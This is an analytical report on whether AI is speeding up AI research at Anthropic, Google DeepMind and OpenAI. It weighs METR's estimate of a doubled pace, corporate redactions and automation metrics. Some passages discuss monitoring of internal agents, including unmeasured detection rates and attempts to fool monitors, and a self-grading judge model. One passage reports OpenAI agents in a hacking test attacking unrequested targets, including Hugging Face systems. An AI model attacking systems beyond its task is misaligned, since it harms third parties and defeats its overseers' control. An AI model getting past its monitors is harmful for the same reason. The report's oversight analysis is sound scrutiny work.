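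The internal models therefore strengthen the case for acceleration, though they are also the hardest data to check. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on a released model, but for internal models they have to trust that Anthropic tested them properly and that METR would have noticed any flaws in the testing.

### What public models show

Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, which seems to contradict METR. But in April, Epoch AI had itself reported an acceleration in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The paper fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability, checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

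These findings are consistent if most of that acceleration happened in 2024, because a trend can be steeper than it was in 2023 without changing further in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's own measure of how long a task models can complete sped up by 40% that October.

The earlier period in METR's comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it starts almost exactly when the first acceleration did. The doubling that METR reports would therefore come on top of the gains from reasoning models, which makes it a more striking claim than a doubling since 2022 or 2023 would be. It also means that the two organisations use "acceleration" to refer to different events.

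Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which models each counted. Epoch AI measures the public frontier across all companies, while METR's headline figure covers one company and includes models that nobody outside it can use. METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, is much closer to what Epoch AI found. A modest speed-up would also be hard to see in a short run of public data. So the August finding is good evidence against a large, industry-wide acceleration in released models, but weak evidence about what was happening inside Anthropic in October.

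Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from METR's own evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, two weeks after the assessment. They concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Because METR ran these evaluations itself, they provide a check that does not depend on a company's internal scores. But rapid improvement can happen at a steady pace as well as a rising one, so the conclusion does not by itself confirm the doubling.

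The difficulty of measurement will affect every later estimate. METR often rates a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Once models can do work that takes people days, testers need much longer tasks and people willing to attempt them for comparison. This makes testing slow and expensive at the time when models are changing fastest.

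### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than automation. The obvious one is more computing power, because models usually get better when companies spend more on training them. But Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace of improvement only if that growth had sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had Anthropic's figures on this, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

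METR was much less sure what explained the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI adds the other 0.8.

The guess is subjective, and Anthropic's own employees disagreed. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that staff often didn't use to test ideas that would have taken a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

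In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the withheld evidence.

Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and only software has sped up, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates that it must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to ten times.

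Ten is close to what the staff said, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. An emoji poll is a crude way to ask, and Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling and calculates what that would require, so the calculation can't show that AI did cause it.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out the computing power used to train models, but companies also use chips for research experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

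In that model, researchers who become four times as productive with the same chips make software progress 2.1 times as fast. If they also get four times as many chips, progress is four times as fast, and the extra chips account for nearly half of the speedup. After making this kind of adjustment, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50%.

His argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute, which he infers from its incentives. METR might have been better able to test this if it hadn't dropped a check of how Anthropic allocated its compute. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had given its researchers more to do with them, one could credit the whole gain to AI. The distinction still matters to governments because they can count and restrict chips far more easily than they can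 limit how much a researcher uses a model.

METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon do so. Most of the measured effect comes from people working faster with AI, which is research automation well short of RSI.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power or data, and found none that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding bears on the objection that experiments need scarce chips. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of the pace does not establish that a second will follow, because the returns to research could still fall below the level needed for it.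 Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the search for bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence on this point.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence behind them. In return, METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

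These terms were better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter METR review published in October. Anthropic had the right to veto that whole document, though it made no redactions. Under the newer terms, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and saw far more evidence. The public learned that this additional evidence existed but did not see most of it.

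Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason is plausible, because the best evidence that a company has sped up its research may well be a description of what it did, and publishing that could speed up a race. Publishing it could also help competitors catch up, so the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold it, and an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

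Full publication might not have settled the question either. METR says much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same documents might therefore have reached a different number, which is a reason to let more than one group see them, even if the public cannot.

Readers can follow the benchmark analysis behind one of METR's two main conclusions and see how the result changes under other assumptions. They mostly have to take METR's word for the other, on AI's share of the acceleration, because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

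### From the February risk report to the August one

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of these reports, and its complaints about the second differed from those about the first.

In February, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and misleading framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI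 could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of information that came out later, including results from its own tests of the model. It advised Anthropic to improve the survey and to report measures that would give earlier warning of progress.

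Anthropic had such measures by the time of its second report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July. It needed them because its models now did so well on its best task-based tests that the tests were no longer informative, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster but not yet doubling its speed.

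METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

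The public statement was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is below 2, but a reader told only that the figure was below 2 could reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5. In February, METR had complained that Anthropic had too little good evidence. In August, the company had better evidence, but its public wording made the result sound further from 2 than the private report did.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

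The number 2 mattered to Anthropic because of the early-warning threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which concerns progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, is the cause.

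METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. But shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already met the threshold.

The second condition is easier to satisfy because it only requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR's guess of 80% clearly meets it, and even Tadepalli's lower share might. The first condition is harder to judge because METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

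Suppose the index rose by an average of 1 point a month in the earlier period, but by 1.3 points a month during its fastest stretch. A current rate of 1.9 would then be only about one and a half times the fastest earlier pace. But if AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers during 2025, the pace without that help was lower than METR's average, and the true acceleration is larger than METR's estimate. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only tasks that are easy to grade.

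The measurements are so uncertain that Anthropic and METR could reasonably disagree by several months about when the threshold is crossed. At twice the old pace, a three-month delay in recognising it would allow as much progress as used to take six months.

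## Anthropic's decision to publicise its own acceleration

METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic invited it. By then, Anthropic had been saying publicly for months that its models were helping to build their successors, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Any assessment of these claims therefore needs to consider both their accuracy and what Anthropic stood to gain by making them.

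### From a forecast in May to a share offering

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that could make a better version of itself without help once a person told it to.

Clark cited the trend in AI capabilities without giving a calculation, but figures that Anthropic published in June allow a rough one. In early 2026, models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and the length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every four months. If the trend continued, it would reach nearly two working years by the end of 2028. A model that could do two years of work unaided could plausibly build another model. But these tasks have a clear test of success,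 so the trend is weak evidence of whether a model could choose what to build. Clark's forecast also covers only one generation, and whether progress would then accelerate explosively depends on how much progress further research yields.

In the same week, the Anthropic Institute, a research group Clark heads inside the company, promised to publish detailed information about how much AI tools had sped up Anthropic's work. It also asked how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions.

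*When AI builds itself* followed on 4 June. It presented evidence on coding and research and described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its successors without them. Anthropic thought a stall was unlikely and that its evidence pointed to the second future. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

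Anthropic's chief executive took a firmer position on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

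His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step does not itself slow AI development, and the other two depend on other companies and governments.

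Anthropic published its three measurements five days after the essay and filed to go public in October. Chan and Huamani reported on 5 November that the company planned to list later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever.

In June, Anthropic used the term "recursive self-improvement" in the strict sense and said that nobody had achieved it yet. In September, Amodei used the term more broadly, for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's own measurements show that it had not achieved recursive self-improvement in the strict sense over the summer, although the change in usage could easily suggest that it had.

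### How Anthropic counted the work that Claude leads

To build its automation index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. The scale goes up to AL5, like Epoch AI's. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the measurements, gives the results for August 2026. Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), more than 90% was at AL3 (collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

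"Led" means less than it sounds, because a person still supervises and approves AL4 work on Epoch AI's version of the scale. For example, Claude can lead the repair of a training run without having helped decide that the run was worth doing.

The results also imply that about two-thirds of the work was rated AL3, just below the level that counts as "led", so the headline figure depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Claude's share would be about 32% if one in ten of the AL3 ratings should have been AL4, and under 20% if a quarter of the AL4 ratings were too high.

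Since Claude draws that line, it is in effect grading its own work. A language model may rate the work of another copy of itself too generously, though it could also rate it too harshly. Some of the records Claude reads may also be its own accounts of what it did. According to Park, outsiders could rely on the index more if companies used the same method and if a third party or another company's model checked the judging model.

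A biased judge can still reveal a trend if the bias stays constant. The rise from 1% in March to 26% in August is too large for a small, steady bias to explain. But the bias could change if Anthropic replaced the judging model, or if Claude wrote a growing share of the records.

Other evidence from Anthropic has the same weakness. In June, it reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic did check its judge in the study of researchers' wrong turns, by running the same test on moments when the researcher had chosen well. It could similarly check the automation index by having researchers rate a random sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

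Even perfect ratings would measure Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. One decision about which training method to scale up may matter more than a thousand routine repairs. Internal records also capture some kinds of work better than others. Two researchers who drop a bad idea over lunch may save weeks of computing without leaving any record. People do most of this unrecorded work, so a sample of records probably overstates Claude's share.

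### Monitoring agents and paying for safety research

The other two measurements concern control over the agents that do this work and the resources that go into making them safe. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. Monitoring software checked every action the agents took and blocked 0.002%, or one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

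Software with complete coverage looks at every action but may still miss harmful ones. If one action in 25,000 were harmful, a monitor that blocks one in 50,000 would miss at least half of the harmful actions, and Anthropic's published figures would not reveal this. The figures lack a detection rate, which testers can measure by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor finds. Park lists that rate, along with independent attempts to fool the monitor, among the things outsiders would need.

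Anthropic examined its use of computing power during the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and 12% of the portion used for AI-led work. Safety research's share of Anthropic's total computing power would be smaller, because the company also uses chips to serve customers.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to the risks of AI. The 6% figure is compatible with this claim, since safety research may need many people and few chips, and a single large training run could have lowered the share that week. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety research. But if Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same definitions, outsiders will be able to see whether the share grows as the models become more capable.

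The compute measurement may be the most useful of the three for governments. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chips and examine logs of what they ran, but whether Claude "led" a task will always be partly a matter of opinion.

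### What eight times as much code means

*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to, measured by the lines each contributor merges into the company's codebase. Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2025 in one place and with 2024 in another. The choice of baseline probably makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

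Anthropic says eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, although this caveat comes well after the figure. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. Because code now takes less effort to write, people also build things they would once have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work benefits customers but may not help develop the next model.

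Code is also only part of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold rise in code would increase the output of a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as reading, thinking and planning experiments. In his simplest model, output is proportional to the product of the square roots of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

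Researchers' overall output still rises by a little under three times when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour would produce the extra code.

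The quality of the extra code matters more. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines of code when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The table applies Kwa's simplest model to each case. The last column assumes a fixed supply of chips for experiments and uses the same labour exponent as Tadepalli's model, 0.55.

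| Assumption about the new code | Rise in useful code | Researcher's output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| It is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| It is 1.5 times as wordy and half has almost no value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's own central estimate is that coding agents made each researcher about 2.5 times as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and one objected to inferring so much from a single measure. The model also depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research. They may instead write more code because it has become more fun, or because colleagues notice it.

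The eightfold figure is therefore reasonable evidence of an acceleration but a poor guide to its size. Code per contributor was about 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, and two quarters later it was eight times the old level. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of those two quarters, so the wordiness of AI-written code probably explains little of the later rise.

### What Anthropic gains and what it risks

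Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI. In June, Amodei called for binding rules that include technical testing of frontier models, modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. That month Anthropic also proposed a framework under which frontier developers would test their strongest models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and publish the results. Evidence that models are speeding up their own development strengthens the case for such rules. The rules could also help Anthropic commercially, because a company that already does much of what they require would find them cheaper to follow than a rival that does not.

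David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called this a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to shape rules to hold back competitors. Anthropic rejects the charge. Rules that suit Anthropic could still be good, and the proposed rules would also bind Anthropic. The charge would be most convincing against a requirement that burdened smaller rivals without reducing any risk, so critics have to argue it for each rule separately.

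Investors are another audience. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the June essay appeared a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a share offering, when it was valued at $965 billion. A company whose models speed up its own research can hope to pull away from its competitors, a prospect that appeals to potential investors. Whether it does pull away depends on the returns to research, because a lead shrinks when those returns are below the threshold.

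Talking openly about the danger may also help Anthropic recruit and keep staff, because researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that publicly shares their concern. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Amodei's essay came days after an employee quit over safety concerns. The timing alone does not show that the resignation prompted the essay.

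Anthropic had much less choice about disclosing in its October filing that it "may imminently meet" its early-warning threshold. US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. This gave Anthropic a legal reason to err on the side of disclosure, so the warning doesn't prove that the company expected to cross the threshold soon.

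Publicity also has disadvantages for Anthropic. It could lead to much stricter laws than the company wants, including limits on the research that produces its best models. It could persuade rivals that automated research works and that they should spend more on it, which would speed up the race. Critics can also use published figures to hold the company to account. Outsiders could not complain that safety research received 6% of research computing until that figure became public in September.

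### Whether the warnings are marketing

Axios called the May announcement partly a "positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on being the responsible AI developer. Nolan wrote that the timing of the June essay made some observers suspect that Anthropic was trying to stir up excitement before the share offering. Clark replied that Anthropic's motivation has always been to "tell the whole story", the benefits as well as the risks. A company would say this whatever its motives were, so Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of them than Clark's statement.

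Anthropic's reporting was more cautious than one would expect if it only wanted to create excitement. It called its eightfold figure an overstatement, reported that no work had reached AL5, and included in a footnote the test in which Claude usually chose worse than the researchers. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's risk report in August put the speedup at less than double, but in September Amodei's essay said that AI was advancing "drastically faster". Anthropic's incentives could explain the difference. A higher figure in the risk report would bring the company closer to its early-warning threshold, while a more dramatic description in the essay would make its request for limits on the whole industry more persuasive. The difference may also have an innocent explanation. The risk report covered the period to mid-July, and if the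 pace was rising, a description written two months later should sound more dramatic. The published record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Actions that were risky for Anthropic deserve more weight than either document, and the most important is its invitation to METR. Anthropic knew that METR was willing to embarrass it, because METR had already concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR what Chan and Huamani quote it as calling "unprecedented access to internal data" in the weeks before its share offering. A company that cared only about its image could have hired a friendlier assessor or none at all.

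But Anthropic gave up less by publicising its speedup than it first appears. METR's finding of a doubled pace is encouraging to investors, even if it alarms people worried about safety. Anthropic also kept the right to redact, and a company gives up less by disclosing a speedup when it keeps the methods behind it private. It also limits how far customers can use its models for their own AI research.

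Embedding evaluators would demand more of Anthropic, because they would stay. Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and let them report incidents and check figures such as the automation index. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Unlike a bank, Anthropic could end the arrangement if it became uncomfortable, at least until a law required the evaluators' presence.

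### The pause that Anthropic has not promised

Fortune's headline on the June essay said that Anthropic was urging a global pause. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI replied that the essay did not call for one. In their view, Anthropic and its competitors make statements vague enough for worried listeners to take as caution and investors as ambition, while the companies carry on as before. When a CNN interviewer asked Clark about a slowdown, he first said that Anthropic would keep building, but then talked about easing off.

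The critics describe the text accurately. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also noted that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but proposed none. Four months earlier, it had dropped a commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

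Anthropic's defence is that if one company stops alone, the main effect is to change which company leads. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. This argument is strongest when the returns to research are high, because rivals' lead would then keep growing, but continuing is also most dangerous under those conditions. If returns are low, a pause would set a company back much less.

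Amodei's September essay goes further than the June position and says that companies must slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk. But he says that pacing does not mean halting training. In the weeks after he published the essay, METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic.

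A company can also slow down without stopping. Anthropic could, for example, move some of its research chips from building stronger models to safety work, which would slow it a little without giving up its place at the frontier. It expects its published figures to change if the industry coordinates on pacing, but that leaves open how much it would change them on its own. The critics' complaint is strongest here, because a modest shift would not require anyone else's agreement.

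*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded on 4 December to a more definite proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He had suggested that companies adopt common limits, and that no company cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

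Kaplan welcomed shared measures but listed drawbacks of setting a limit on loss. Loss does not measure progress in the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

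## How Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe the same trend

Anthropic's two largest American rivals also use AI for much of their research, but they describe the results differently. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing a fast-growing amount of work and seemed to be accelerating research, but it gave no figure for the overall pace. A month later, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its research as a whole. The accounts differ partly because the companies measured different things, and perhaps also because they had different reasons for reporting.

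### Google DeepMind in October and in November

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), written for one of its newest models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a better model. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Google DeepMind tracks its progress with an internal capability index, which had kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But one high score could also be the start of an acceleration. As with Anthropic's Mythos models, outsiders would need scores for later models to tell whether it was.

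Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article sceptical of an imminent intelligence explosion, reports that by September AI was completing 91.3% of the code changes inside Google DeepMind. Only 11.9% of merge requests (proposed changes to the shared codebase) were "fully autonomous", meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

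The cut-off at three rounds makes the 88% figure hard to interpret. A change would count as fully autonomous even if a researcher put an entire idea into two detailed instructions, but would count as needing a person if the researcher asked for a third round just to fix a variable's name. The figure shows that people are still involved in most changes, but it is a poor measure of how much they contribute.

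Anthropic's automation index shows similar results to Google DeepMind's figures, although Anthropic rated research tasks and Google DeepMind counted code changes. At both companies, AI is involved in about nine-tenths of the work measured and does a minority of it largely by itself. But METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, while Google DeepMind reports no significant change in its own. Automation figures alone therefore can't show how fast a company is progressing.

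Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much less cautious in an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, the term covered AI systems helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this loop runs without people, and he said that people would keep overseeing it.

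Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. This could be important, because deciding which experiments get chips is close to deciding what to research. But it could be routine if the agents only schedule jobs within a budget that people have set.

### Whether the two statements are compatible

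Kavukcuoglu was describing research automation, which the October report also found. AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up because ideas get harder to find. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points last year, all of it due to people. This year the easiest ideas are gone, so people working alone would manage only 7 points, but with AI's help the total is again 10. AI is responsible for nearly a third of this year's progress, but the acceleration factor is 1 because the index rose by the same amount as last year.

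The two statements also use different measures of speed. Kavukcuoglu linked RSI to a faster launch schedule, and Faisal counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. Those models trade off speed and depth differently, so they are more like versions of one generation than successive generations. AI could help a company finish and test variants much more quickly while its best model improves at the usual rate.

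The passage of time is a weaker explanation. Frontier training runs take months, so Google DeepMind had probably done much of the work on all four models by the time it published its October finding.

The two accounts of what caused the gains are harder to reconcile. In October, Google DeepMind's safety report attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment. In a November interview, the company's chief gave RSI much of the credit for the model family that includes Argon. Both could be true if the investment included heavy use of agents, but then the report omitted an important detail. Either way, someone who read only the report would have a very different picture from someone who read only the interview.

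### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has committed to automating AI research more openly than Google DeepMind has. It set a target date for an automated research intern, followed by a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

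The best-known number in OpenAI's September post is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI added up the running time of all the agents in its research organisation, including agents started by other agents, and divided the total into eight-hour days. eWeek calculates that this equals 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day. Before June 2026 the agents' total was below the human total, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months.

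This growth is striking, but it is growth in activity, not necessarily in achievement. An agent that watches a training run for six hours adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding a serious flaw in it, and four agents that try the same failed idea are all counted. The ratio is also a poor guide to a typical employee's use, because a few heavy users may account for much of it. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computation a day, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million. These figures are based on the prices that outside developers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

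The news coverage lost some of these distinctions. Kahn wrote that the agents "produce more than three days of research output" for each day that people work, although OpenAI had measured only their running time. He also reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, whereas OpenAI had written that several teams had noticed falling attendance and one had stopped holding them.

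OpenAI's other measures are closer to research itself. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew a great deal over that time, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. Tadepalli raised the same problem with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

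To see what researchers delegate, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. This suggests people still choose the direction of the research. However, the share of text may understate the agents' role in planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for a project runs to thousands of lines.

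In November, OpenAI updated its account in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* and added its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is closer to what METR used at Anthropic. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. By then, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

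The success rates also have a selection problem. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks probably include much of the messier work, where AI may do worse. The trend is more informative than the rates themselves, as long as the mix of tasks stays similar.

### OpenAI's case for public tracking

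OpenAI says it publishes these figures because the public can't help govern AI without knowing how AI develops inside companies. In an earlier policy blueprint, OpenAI called for a rule requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI. It promised to continue without a rule, "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". That condition allows OpenAI to withhold whatever it considers sensitive, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence.

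A tracking rule would also need to define recursive self-improvement (RSI). *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a Korean summary of the September post, notes that OpenAI uses the abbreviation RSI throughout without spelling it out. The definition is in a policy document linked from the post. If a rule left the term undefined, Google DeepMind could comply by reporting a steady index and OpenAI by reporting a tripling of agent time.

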